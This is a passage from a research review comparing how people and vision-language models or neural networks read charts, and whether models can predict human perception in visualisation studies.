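Some errors probably had little to do with vision. When one colour or shape was an outlier, the models nearly always found it if it had fewer marks than the others but nearly always missed it if it had more, perhaps because they interpreted "outlier" too narrowly.

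Models can score well on older benchmarks despite visual weaknesses. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 1,250 questions from ChartQA, a widely used test, and found that the text printed in the charts was enough to answer 81 percent of them.

### Which questions are hard

CHART-6, a set of 851 questions from six tests of chart reading, provides the closest match between human and machine testing. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people on these questions and scored both by the same rules. Most of the human data came from earlier studies, including one with 1,135 people. The strongest model, GPT-4V (2023), did clearly worse than people on several tests and came close on others. Depending on the model, only 32 to 83 percent of answers were in a usable form, so the researchers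 calculated scores with and without the unusable ones.

Verma and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and compared how often it was right with the share of people who were right. The highest correlation between any model and people on each test ranged from only 0.21 to 0.63. By comparing random halves of the human group, they estimated that a perfect model of people could have reached at least 0.89. Noise in the human data therefore can't explain the mismatch, though it might explain the near-zero correlations on bar charts.

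The results looked very different when accuracy was averaged within broad types of question. GPT-4V's averages correlated with people's at 0.94. The 0.90 correlation for GPT-4o-mini also compares difficulty by task, so that model may still have misread different charts from the ones people misread.

The five studies differ greatly in how well they matched the two sides:

| Study | Human scores | Same images? | Same question? | Same scoring? |
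|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poonam and colleagues | 1984 and 2018 | Same drawing rules as in 2018, but not as in 1984 | Largely | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1984, 2010 and 2018 | Same drawing rules as in 2018, but not as in 1984 or 2010 | Ratios for models, percentages for people | No, different units |
| Jenna Kang and colleagues | Earlier studies | At most for the standard designs | Similar, with several wordings for the model | Compared by task difficulty |
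| Mukherjee and colleagues | None | – | – | – |
| Verma and colleagues | Earlier studies and one new group | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Models from 2026

None of these five studies tested the leading models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so their results don't show the limits of current models. Athreya and Malladi compared people with 45 more recent models, but on grouping shapes and colours, not reading values.

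The closest thing to an up-to-date test of elementary encodings is a pilot study of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. In *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, Yang and Chen (2026) showed the model a single mark, such as a line or a circle, and let it choose a number for the size. They then showed it another mark of the same kind and asked for that mark's size on the same scale. They used 48 pairs for each of 12 encodings and fitted Stevens' power law to most of the results.

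GPT-5.5's exponents for length, area and angle were between 0.985 and 1.001. People's exponent for area is usually below 1, so GPT-5.5 did not share this bias. However, the prompts asked it to explain its reasoning briefly before answering, so it may have estimated a circle's width and calculated the area from that. Its errors were smallest for length, followed by area, angle and slope. All six networks of 2018 also had smaller errors for area than for angle, while Cleveland and McGill ranked angle ahead of area for people.

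The exponents were negative for three colour scales, so GPT-5.5 tended to give lower numbers to colours that stood for higher values. With greys, it seems to have used the brightness scale common in computing, where black is 0 and white is 255, but darker greys stood for higher values in the test. This is a different convention rather than a failure to see the colours, and the model had no legend showing which convention applied.

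*How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?* (Loza and Monadjemi, 2026) tested four models, but no people, on reading the probability of winning a game from five kinds of chart. GPT-4o had the smallest average error, 8.3 points, followed by Qwen3-VL (11.8), Gemma-4 (12.8) and Granite 3.2 (20.3). The average error was near zero for pie charts and 7.8 points for bar charts, although bar charts usually produce smaller errors than pie charts. Pie charts suit this question because they show a share of a whole directly. Every probability was also a multiple of 5 percent, so rounding could make an answer exactly right.

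Broader benchmarks include newer models but test language and knowledge as well as chart reading. On *MInfoVisQA* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 77 to 87 percent of questions about infographics correctly, depending on the language. On *Chartography* (2026), the best model set-up passed only 45 percent of its attempts at questions about professional charts, but the researchers had selected questions that were hard for leading models.

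The 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) include counting regions and connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1 percent on them, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 percent. Models in mid-2026 therefore still had serious visual weaknesses, but the puzzles don't measure how much those weaknesses affect chart reading.

### Prompts, image size and tools

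The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's score on an eye chart. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could say which way each symbol on a chart points. Claude got 98.6 percent right with full instructions and 50.1 percent with a shorter version.

The format of the answer options also affects accuracy. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) asked a small Qwen model which of nine places in a photograph contained a certain object. The model was right 68.5 percent of the time when the options were in words, but only 20 percent when they were pixel coordinates. A researcher who had tested only coordinates might have attributed the errors to the model's vision.

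Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these problems but can bias models towards one position. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) asks models to compare two charts, then swaps the charts and asks again. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95 percent on this strict test, while DeepSeek-VL chose whichever chart came first 99.9 percent of the time.

Human scores also depend on the procedure. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about images from ten general vision benchmarks. People got 66.9 percent right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only six beat the second. Kang and colleagues recommend the second procedure as the standard because it is closer to how researchers test models.

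Image size can limit how accurately a model reads a chart. If software shrinks a chart from 1,000 pixels wide to 250, a 4-pixel difference between two bars becomes a single pixel. Enlarging a chart adds no detail, but it changes how many patches cover each bar. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses charts 1,344 pixels wide for one model and 448 for another, so each bar is three times as wide for the first. A difference in accuracy between the two models may therefore come partly from the image sizes.

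Giving a model tools changes what its score measures. A model that can run code could count the pixels in two bars and divide one count by the other. *ChartAgent* (2025), a system that lets a model work on a chart in several steps, reports gains of up to 65 percent on bar charts and 62 percent on pie charts without printed values. Measuring pixels is useful for extracting data, but it is like using a ruler, and Haehn and colleagues had told people not to measure. To support a claim about perception, researchers should report the model's score with its tools switched off. A second score with tools on would show how much of its accuracy comes from measuring.

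## Using models to predict how people read charts

A designer with 50 possible versions of a chart can't test them all on people. A stand-in is a model that predicts how people would respond, so the designer can test fewer versions. Its predictions have to be right, but it doesn't have to read charts accurately itself or work the way human vision does. Evidence that the predictions are right has to come from people and designs that weren't used to build the model, because designers would use it to predict how new people respond to new designs.

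To predict how people read charts, researchers can train a network on people's answers, or train it on correct answers and check whether it makes the same errors as people. Suppose two scatterplots have correlations of 0.60 and 0.65, and 65 percent of people pick the second as more strongly correlated. A network that learned perfectly from correct answers would never make the mistake that the other 35 percent make. People's answers include that mistake, but training on them takes thousands of human judgments and covers only the kinds of chart those people saw.

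### Training on people's answers

In *How Can Deep Neural Networks Aid Visualization Perception Research?*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained CNNs on people's comparisons of scatterplots. In each trial, people saw two plots side by side and chose the one that showed the more correlated data. One plot had a fixed correlation between 0.3 and 0.8. The other plot's correlation was higher or lower by 0.25 to 2 just noticeable differences (JNDs). The 630 participants made 96 judgments each. One group of 210 saw plots of 100 dots, another saw plots of 200 dots, and a third saw plots of 100 dots that included five outliers.

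In the first study, the researchers trained 29 CNN designs on the plots of 100 dots and tested them on judgments held back from training. The best, all versions of VGG-16 and VGG-19, predicted 77.1 to 77.2 percent of people's choices. But people had picked the plot with the higher correlation 76.6 percent of the time, so a program that always gave the correct answer would have done almost as well. Of the 3,990 test judgments, the best network predicted only about 24 more than such a program would have. Some of that advantage may reflect people's tendency to choose the plot on the right, which they did in about 54 percent of judgments.

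Much simpler models also matched the CNNs. Yang and colleagues fitted logistic regressions, which turn a few numbers into the probability of a left or right answer. These predicted 76.7 to 77.0 percent of people's choices from the true correlations of the two plots alone, and 77.2 to 77.3 percent from only the area of an ellipse fitted around each cloud of dots. The VGG networks, which have over 100 million weights, were no more accurate. AlexNet predicted less than 55 percent of people's choices, although it could learn the correct answers.

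We cannot tell from these data how much better a model could have done. The program drew new plots for every person, so we cannot measure how often people agree on the same plots and use that as a ceiling for models. If people's mistakes on a given pair are pure chance, no model can do better than always predicting the correct answer.

The first study also didn't test the models on new people, because the researchers split each person's 96 judgments between training, validation and test. The second study is better in this respect, since its three groups had no members in common. The researchers applied models trained on the first group to the other two without retraining. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on the new group's own answers.

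| Model | 200 dots | 100 dots with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | −0.3 points | 0.0 |
| Regressions on true correlations | −1.5 to −1.6 | −0.8 to −1.1 |
| Regressions on ellipse area | −0.9 | −0.8 to 0.0 |

VGG-19's predictions carried over to new people and new data with almost no loss, while most of the regressions lost about a point. Part of the regressions' loss may come from their term for each person's leaning to the left or right, which doesn't help with new people. The new plots had the same size, dots and colour as the old ones, so the result hardly tests new designs.

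In the third study, Yang and colleagues examined a single VGG-19. It predicted that people would make mistakes only when two plots differed by one JND or less, so it is little help in finding charts that badly mislead people. The researchers also generated 22,016 images that strongly activated the network's filters and sorted them into groups. Some groups showed blurred ellipses, dots or sloping lines, which suggests that the network used the density of the dots and the shape of the cloud. Experiments could test whether people use these cues too. The researchers warn against using such networks instead of running experiments with people.

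### Ranking designs by how well a network learns them

A designer may only need to know which of two designs people will read better. In *Toward automatic comparison of visualization techniques* (2019), Giovannangeli, Bourqui and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this without human data. They trained the same kind of neural network on the same task separately for each design, then compared the best network from each. They applied the method to drawings of networks, in tasks such as counting connections.

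Researchers can test only a few designs on people and often choose them without strong evidence. Predicting results with a model is meant to help them choose before a user study, not to replace the study. In *Impacts of the Numbers of Colors and Shapes on Outlier Detection*, Giovannangeli, Giot and colleagues (2021) used a trained model to narrow down the combinations of colours and shapes, then tested people on finding the outlier.

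The method assumes that designs that are easier for a network are also easier for people. *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Correlations with Human Subjects* calls this a strong assumption that researchers have not studied deeply. It doesn't always hold. Haehn and colleagues' 2018 networks ranked bar and pie charts in the same order as people did, but not area and angle. A design can also rank low because the training settings didn't suit it. Researchers who use the method to choose designs for a user study should therefore include one or two that the network did badly on, so that they can find out when the method is wrong.

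### Predicting correlation judgments from image statistics

Reda and colleagues, in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, also trained a model on correct answers, but limited the information it received to what early human vision is thought to keep. To do this, they used a model of texture perception published by Portilla and Simoncelli in 2000. It passes an image through filters that respond to edges in four orientations, then shrinks and blurs the image and repeats this at coarser scales. It then summarises the responses in about 1,000 statistics, such as the average response of each filter and how strongly the responses of two filters are correlated, which don't preserve the exact positions of the dots.

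To compare two scatterplots, the program subtracts the statistics of the right-hand plot from those of the left-hand one. A linear classifier multiplies each difference by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total gives the answer. Reda and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs at each of six correlations from 0.3 to 0.8. The label for each pair was the plot that actually had the higher correlation, so the training used no human judgments.

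They then simulated 100 participants, each with 400 new pairs at every correlation level. For each simulated participant and level, they fitted a Weibull curve to the share of correct answers. The usual form for a choice between two options is

P(correct) = 1 − ½ exp(−(Δr/λ)^k)

where Δr is the difference in correlation, and λ and k set the position and steepness of the curve. Accuracy starts at 50 percent when the plots are equally correlated and rises towards 100 percent. The JND is the difference at which it reaches 75 percent, which works out as λ(ln 2)^(1/k).

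The human data came from a 2014 study by Harrison, Yang, Franconeri and Chang, who calculated JNDs by a different rule, so Reda and colleagues fitted the same curve to the original human answers. At all six levels, the model's average JND fell within or just outside the 95 percent confidence interval for people. At a correlation of about 0.4, two plots had to differ in correlation by about 0.1 to be told apart. Both people and the model could detect smaller differences when the correlation was higher.

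The model matched people's average performance but not how much they differed from one another. All 100 simulated participants were the same classifier tested on different random plots, so their results differed only by chance. A designer therefore can't use the model to predict how the least accurate tenth of readers will do.

### Whether other models would fit as well

The falling JNDs are weaker evidence for this model than they may appear, because much simpler rules also produce them. One is to compare the areas of the ellipses around the two clouds, the measure that worked well for Yang and colleagues. If the horizontal and vertical spread of the dots stays the same, this area is proportional to √(1 − r²). Suppose an observer notices any difference in area of at least 5 percent. The correlation must then rise from 0.4 to 0.49 for the observer to notice a change, but only from 0.8 to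 0.82.

Another possibility is sampling error, which does not involve vision. If a program draws 100 dots at random from a population with correlation r, the correlation of those dots will vary around r with a standard error of about (1 − r²)/10. Even a calculator that computed the dots' correlation exactly would therefore sometimes choose the wrong plot, and would have a JND of about 0.095(1 − r²).

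| Correlation of the first plot | JND from a 5% difference in ellipse area | JND of an exact calculation on random dots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both rules give a JND close to people's 0.1 at a correlation of 0.4, and both give smaller JNDs as the correlation rises. The 5 percent in the first rule is arbitrary, and a different figure would raise or lower every value in the column. The second rule applies only if the labels referred to the intended correlation of each plot. If the program adjusted the dots to have exactly that correlation, calculating it from the dots would produce no errors. Reda and colleagues write that they sampled data at each target correlation, which could mean either.

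The size of the model's JNDs may also depend on how much training it had. The classifier had about 1,000 weights to fit, and more training pairs would probably have made it more sensitive. If so, the model would match people's average only at a certain amount of training. Doubling the number of training pairs would test whether the JNDs change. A stronger test would be to run the ellipse rule and the image model on the same plots, look for pairs on which they disagree, and show those pairs to people.

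### The case for replacing studies of encodings

Reda and colleagues use this result to argue that researchers should stop running graphical perception experiments to establish which encodings work best. Their first reason is that accuracy depends on the encoding, the task, the data and small details of the design, which all affect one another, so no series of experiments could cover every combination.

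Their second reason is that people see an image, not the rule that produced it. In one experiment, people had to pick the odd one out of four maps. A rainbow colour scale worked best and a single-hue scale worst, although guidelines advise against rainbow scales because hues have no natural order from low to high. The rainbow split each map into visible bands, which made differences in the overall distribution easier to see. When the odd map differed only in a small local feature, the single-hue scale worked best. The task and type of data were the same both times, so a ranking of encodings couldn't have predicted the reversal.

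These are good reasons to want a model that works from images, but they don't show that this model is good enough. Its only test used one task and one type of chart, with the same dots throughout, so the test didn't compare encodings. The model also hasn't predicted the reversal with colour scales, which is the kind of result it would have to explain.

Reda and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to show that the model works on other charts and tasks, distinguishes good designs from bad ones and fails where people fail. They suggest a test with parallel coordinates, which show each data point as a line between two vertical axes. People usually judge correlation less well from these than from scatterplots, but do unexpectedly well when the correlation is weakly negative. A good model should reproduce this exception. The researchers also accept that their model leaves out memory, attention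 and reasoning, and that tasks that depend on these still require user studies.

Applying the model to a new chart or task also requires training a new classifier on correct answers. Comparing two designs is then similar to what Giovannangeli and colleagues did, except that the image statistics stay fixed. Researchers need human results to tell whether this restriction makes the ranking more accurate, so they would have to run more experiments with people, at least for a while, before the model could replace such experiments.

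### Combining measured steps

Another approach measures how people do on simple tasks and combines the measurements to predict how people will do on new ones. Long, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Decoding Operators*, break chart reading into simple steps and measure the bias and spread of people's errors on each. One step is moving by eye from a dot to the matching place on an axis. They model the result as a normal distribution centred on the true position plus a personal bias, with a standard deviation proportional to the dot's distance from the axis.

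Long and colleagues measured this step in 20 people, with ten trials each. The same people then estimated the average height of 60 dots in a scatterplot of a different size and shape. The researchers predicted these estimates under six possible strategies without fitting anything to the answers. In one strategy, a person carries every dot across to the axis and averages the results. In another, the person averages the dots around the middle of the plot and carries only that average across.

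One of the six strategies predicted both the bias and the spread of the answers, whereas Reda and colleagues' model didn't match the spread. Because the task was new, this was also a harder test of generalisation than Yang and colleagues ran. However, testing six strategies gave more chances of a good fit than testing one, and the measurements came from the people whose answers the strategy predicted. A better test would choose this strategy in advance and use it to predict new people's answers on another task.

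### Predicting brain activity

A model standing in for people can also predict measurements other than their answers. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) tested TRIBE V2, a model from Meta that predicts activity across the surface of the brain. Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people exposed to video, sound or text. The paper compares the model's predictions with the results of a 2018 study by Walden and colleagues, who scanned 20 people answering questions about bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts.

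The researchers gave the model the original charts as silent three-second videos. For each brain region in which the 2018 study had found a difference, they checked whether the model predicted more activity for the same type of chart. It did so in 11 of 14 cases: seven of nine for colour charts and four of five for grey ones. Random guessing would match at least 11 cases about 3 percent of the time if the regions were independent, which they probably aren't. Always predicting more activity for surface charts would have been correct in eight cases.

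The match covers only the direction of each difference, and some of the predicted differences were close to zero. The people in the scanner were also solving problems, while the model received no question. This may explain some disagreements in the frontal regions, but probably not the one in the left parietal lobe, which handles spatial information. Since the model gives one response for the whole population, it can't predict differences between people. Nasirzadeh Orang and While see the model as a possible cheap way to screen designs. Someone would first have to show that the predicted activity is related to how well people read a chart, because a designer can't judge which chart is better from higher activity in a region alone.

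### Language models as participants

The easiest method to set up is to give a language model the instructions of a user study and have it answer as a participant. Miller, Wallinger and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles*, tried this with a study of network diagrams, which show nodes joined by lines. The participants saw two drawings of the same network and said which had less stress, or that both had the same amount. Stress measures how poorly the distances between nodes in a drawing match the number of steps between them in the network.

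The human study had two groups of novices and one of experts. Both novice groups received an explanation and did nine practice questions, but only the trained group learned which answers were right. Experts received only brief instructions. The models' prompts contained similar information, with the nine questions and their answers included only in the trained condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

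| Condition | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| Trained | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
| Expert | 77.2 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 54.2 |

With training, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 came within 4 points of people, but they would have been misleading stand-ins for them. Novices who had learned the right answers to the practice questions were about 8 points more accurate than untrained novices. The models gained at most 3 points from seeing the questions with their answers, so a researcher using them to test this kind of training would have concluded that it hardly helped. People were most accurate in the expert condition, where the models were least accurate, probably because calling a model an expert in the prompt doesn't supply the missing explanation.

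The averages also hid a large difference on pairs with equal stress. People got about half of these right, while GPT-4o and Gemini almost never did because they rarely chose "the same". Miller and colleagues advise against replacing people in evaluations, but see a use for the models in pilot studies, for example to check whether a task is far too easy or too hard. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

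A designer might also want to know how well inexperienced readers will understand a chart. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three personas with low, medium and high chart-reading skill. The prompt for the low-skill persona described someone who rarely sees charts and struggles with most types. The model answered the 53 questions of the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, for which results from 191 people were available.

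| Reader | Correct answers | Correlation with people's order of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill persona | 75% | 0.31 |
| Medium-skill persona | 73% | 0.24 |
| High-skill persona | 75% | 0.23 |
| No persona | 69% | 0.44 |
| People | 65% | – |

The low-skill persona did as well as the high-skill one and better than the average person. The low-skill human group consisted of people who answered at most 27 questions correctly, or about half. Whether a question separated the two personas was almost unrelated to whether it separated weak from strong human readers (correlation −0.08). Overall, the model's answers were also less like people's with a persona than without one. A model prompted to struggle with a chart may still read it correctly and give the right answer.

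Claude did worse than people on questions about finding clusters, though, getting at most half right while people got 74 percent. A designer who relied on it would worry too much about clusters and too little about other tasks. Panda recommends personas only for early comparisons between designs. Even that seems generous for personas of different skill levels, since they didn't produce the difference they were meant to simulate.

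### Validating a stand-in

Suppose a newspaper has 12 map designs, can test 200 people, and wants a model that predicts which maps readers will misread. It should show the same maps to many people to tell which errors are common and which are chance. It should then build the model from the answers of 150 people on nine designs, and test it on the other 50 people and the other three designs. Repeating this with different people and designs left out shows whether the result depended on which ones were left out.

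Some individual answers are unpredictable, which limits the accuracy of any model that has to predict them. When 70 percent of people choose the left-hand map, a model that knows only the maps can be right about at most 70 percent of them. If the model has to predict the average error on each map instead, researchers can estimate the ceiling by comparing two random halves of the held-out people.

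The researchers should also compare the model with a simple baseline. For predicting people's choices, this could be a program that always gives the correct answer. For predicting the size of their errors, it could be a regression on one or two obvious measurements, such as the difference in brightness between neighbouring areas. If the baseline's predictions correlate with people's errors at 0.60, the model's at 0.65 and those of other people at 0.80, the model closes only a quarter of the gap between the baseline and other people, which may not justify the extra work. If the newspaper cares about its weakest readers, the researchers should also check whether the model predicts the spread of people's answers.

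A model that passes can reduce a long list of designs to a short one. Before the newspaper adopts a design, it should write down the model's prediction and test that design on new people, together with the current design and at least one that was left off the short list. If people read that last design best, the newspaper has found an error that testing only the short-listed designs would have missed. It should repeat the check when the designs, the readers or the version of the model changes.

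## What shared or different errors say about human perception

A stand-in has to predict people's answers, but it doesn't have to explain them. Many researchers also want an explanation, and they use the errors of people and networks as evidence about how people see. They commonly draw one of three inferences:

- People and the network make the same errors, so they work in the same way.
- They make different errors, so they work in different ways.
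- The network does the task without a certain mechanism, so people don't need that mechanism either.

Two readers work in the same way if they take the same information from a chart and use the same steps to turn it into an answer. Their errors are only indirect evidence of what information they took or which steps they used.

### Same errors, same way of working

People and the 2018 networks both read bars about twice as accurately as pies. This may only mean that pies are harder for any reader. All the bars start from one line, so a reader has to locate only the top of each, while a pie slice has two edges that can point in any direction.

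Suppose a simple measuring program locates every edge with the same random error. Its estimate of a slice combines two of these errors, so it is √2, or about 1.4, times as uncertain as its estimate of a bar. The ratio of two slices is also at least 1.4 times as uncertain as the ratio of two bars. The program therefore shows much of the same effect without eyes or learned filters. Researchers could use it as a baseline and check whether people and a network still misread the same pies after accounting for the difficulty it predicts.

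Even a distinctive error shared by people and networks can have different causes. Funke and colleagues mention a network that reproduced the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture that seems to turn. People need small eye movements or blinks to see the illusion, but the network had neither.

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that one system can predict another without working the same way. A digital clock, for example, predicts a mechanical clock perfectly but works quite differently. The paper also describes a network that matched the activity of neurons in monkeys for the wrong reason. Researchers trained the network on photographs with an added patch of pixels whose position gave away the object's category, and the network learned to rely on the patch. To compare the network with the monkeys, they measured how differently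 the neurons responded to each pair of images, did the same for the network, and correlated the two sets of differences. With certain patch positions, the network matched the monkey data as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The researchers had chosen those positions to fit the monkey data, so the result shows that a high correlation can mislead, but not how often it does.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often the model that best predicts a set of answers is not the one that produced them. They fitted each of 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three photographs. Each fitted network in turn then produced artificial answers, made as variable as people's. They fitted all 20 networks from scratch to each set of artificial answers and checked which network predicted it best.

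Even with millions of artificial answers, the network that had produced them ranked first less than 80 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, so the method is informative. But its mistakes were systematic, and some networks tended to rank first on answers they had not produced. Fitting the networks made them better at predicting people's answers but harder to tell apart. A real study is harder still, because the candidates may not include the way people read charts.

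### Different errors, different ways of working

Networks of the same design can make very different errors if they trained on different images. For example, networks trained only on small ratios misread large ones, while those trained on the full range did not. Noise can also hide errors that two readers share, and the answer format can create differences between their errors, as when people round to the nearest 5.

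Firestone uses two cases from psychology to show how researchers can deal with this. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats. They therefore seem to expect objects to fall, but poor control of their hands hides this. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tract is unsuitable. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language, and he still didn't learn its grammar. A difference that remains after researchers remove such obstacles is much better evidence than the original difference. Firestone adds that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural Brain-Score, despite having a human brain.

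The CNNs' reliance on texture set them apart from people on images such as the cat with an elephant's skin, but it partly disappeared when researchers trained CNNs on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object. These networks answered by shape. The original networks did work differently from people, since they relied on texture, but it would have been wrong to infer that CNNs in general can't use shape.

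Wichmann and Geirhos put more weight on differences in errors. They describe a study in which networks recognised 70 to 80 percent of ordinary photographs. Most of the networks recognised less than 20 percent of objects seen from slightly unusual angles, which the researchers had selected to fool networks. People recognise such objects easily. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that one could also collect distorted images that networks recognise well and people don't, and that both sets could not exist if people and networks recognised objects similarly.

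A similar argument applies to the bar charts that Cui and colleagues altered. Slightly thicker outlines could ruin their network's estimates, while people coped with even the largest changes in outline width, so the trained network was not reading those charts as people do. People's answers alone show that outline width matters little to human perception. The network's failure adds only that a method can read the original charts accurately and still be disrupted by thicker outlines.

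### Solving a task without the mechanism

Psychologists believe that people recognise a closed outline by contour integration, or linking separate pieces of line into a whole. Funke and colleagues tested whether a network needs contour integration to do the same. Their images were 256 by 256 pixels and showed black lines on grey. Each had a main outline of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, and several shorter open lines as distractors.

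People shown two images in turn correctly chose the one with the closed outline 88 percent of the time. A ResNet-50, pre-trained on photographs and then trained on these images, classified 99.95 percent correctly. This accuracy alone does not show that the network had learned what a closed outline is, for example by integrating contours.

The researchers then tested the network on 15 variations without further training. It did well with moderately curved outlines, outlines with more segments, and images without distractors. When the lines changed in width or colour, it did little better than guessing. People scored 91 percent when the lines were white instead of black. This suggests the network was not doing the task as people do, although Funke and colleagues accept Firestone's point that a network can fail such a test despite having a similar underlying ability.

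To test whether the task requires contour integration, the researchers trained BagNet-33, the CNN that sees only patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It still got close to 90 percent right. Its heat maps showed that it used a shortcut. The distractors in the training images had only long segments, so a short segment with a loose end had to belong to an open outline. BagNet-33 could detect this in a single patch without following the outline.

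A model can therefore score almost 90 percent on these images without contour integration. When the images also contained distractors with short segments, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50's near-perfect score did not depend heavily on the same shortcut. People may still use contour integration on these images, even though a shortcut exists.

A network's success shows that a mechanism is unnecessary only if researchers can be sure that the network doesn't have it. BagNet-33's design prevents it from linking pieces of line that lie far apart, so its success can show that such linking is unnecessary. ResNet-50 combines information from the whole image and might have learned some form of contour integration, so its success can't show this.

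The second case concerns feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test has 23 problems, each with two groups of images that follow different rules. Some rules concern position, such as whether one shape is inside another, and others concern whether two shapes are the same. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre reported that CNNs learned many of the position rules easily but did little better than guessing on same-different rules. For one of these, people needed six examples, while the best CNN had learned nothing useful from a million. A version with attention did not have this difficulty, so they concluded that feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory are probably important for such reasoning.

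The 2018 networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues tried ResNet-50, a much deeper network that also has no feedback and had been pre-trained on photographs. With 28,000 training images, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems. Feedback had helped in the earlier set-up, but the task does not require it.

Wichmann and Geirhos conclude that no task strictly requires feedback, because if a network sends information back through the same layers five times, a longer network can do the same calculation with five copies of those layers in a row. They add that feedback still has practical advantages, since a brain that reuses its neurons needs fewer of them and less energy. People may therefore use feedback for a task that a network can do without it.

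Firestone still treats the same-different problem as a real difference between people and the CNNs of 2018. Neither blurred vision nor a limited choice of answers can explain the networks' failure, and even ducklings can learn a similar task. He describes the later solution as inefficient and based on brute force. Funke and colleagues found that ResNet-50 learned same-different rules less well than position rules from 1,000 images, but they consider it unfair to compare a network trained on so few examples with people, who have had a lifetime of practice.

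ResNet-50's success also doesn't show that it learned "same" as a general idea. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) offer a same-different test in ten visual styles, such as filled polygons and open squares. They report that people manage all ten without training, while networks often do poorly on styles they weren't trained on. Researchers agree that networks can do the task, but still dispute how much training they need and how far their learning carries over.

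Cui and colleagues' network read charts whose marked bars stand in separate groups to within about a tenth of a point, so the task can be done without eye movements or memory of a bar's height. But people may still rely on both, and memory errors could be one reason they find these charts harder than charts with neighbouring bars.

### Whether networks can model human vision

Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks are not good models of how people recognise objects. They object to judging a network by how well it predicts human answers or brain activity across a large, varied set of images, because many features of the images could produce the match. They want researchers to change one thing at a time and check whether the network responds as people do.

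A network's rank on Brain-Score, for example, doesn't reveal whether it uses shape or texture, because Brain-Score averages the results of different tests. Its human data include the 17 sets of altered photographs from 2021, which tested particular ideas, such as whether people recognise objects by shape. Ranks can also change greatly with the data. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from the early visual cortex, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, placing it outside the top 110.

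Linsley and colleagues add that the problem is getting worse as networks get better at recognising objects. Better object recognition went with more accurate predictions of neuron activity in monkeys until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The best networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made worse predictions. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognised objects better than people did, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a 2019 network.

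The parts of a photograph that networks rely on have also become less like the parts that people consider important. Players of an online game marked the parts that helped them recognise an object, mostly the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. In one example, people recognised a hare by its head, while a vision transformer relied partly on the grass.

Bowers and colleagues received two main replies. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology, in which researchers can study the broad picture without neglecting individual findings. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept much of the criticism but blame the networks' training data and objectives. They trained networks to rely on the parts of photographs that people had marked, which brought the networks'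 strategies closer to people's. Linsley and colleagues report that such training also improved predictions of the monkey neurons, although the networks were not trained on neuron data.

That last result is the strongest evidence for the reply, because agreement about the marked parts was the goal of the training. It shows that better training can reduce the mismatch, but not that training can remove it. It is also the kind of prediction score that Bowers and colleagues distrust. Linsley and colleagues fit each network to part of the neuron data before testing its predictions on the rest. Avitan and Golan found that such fitting can favour the wrong model, though they studied human choices rather than neurons. Whether or not better training works, researchers would still need controlled experiments to find out how the resulting networks process images.

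Wichmann and Geirhos call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects, but think rapid progress may change this. They also think that even the best available predictor of human object recognition may explain little about it, because nobody can follow how a network's millions of connections produce an answer.

All this work is about recognising objects. A network that fails to recognise objects as people do might still compare lengths as they do, and experiments on object recognition cannot settle whether it does.

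### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment changes something that should matter under one explanation but not under another. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post, describes a network that seemed to classify objects made of several parts as well as people did. When researchers swapped the positions of the parts, so that what had been above was now below, people changed their classification but the network did not. A similar experiment with charts could show people and networks the same change, such as a wider space between two bars, while keeping the bars the same.

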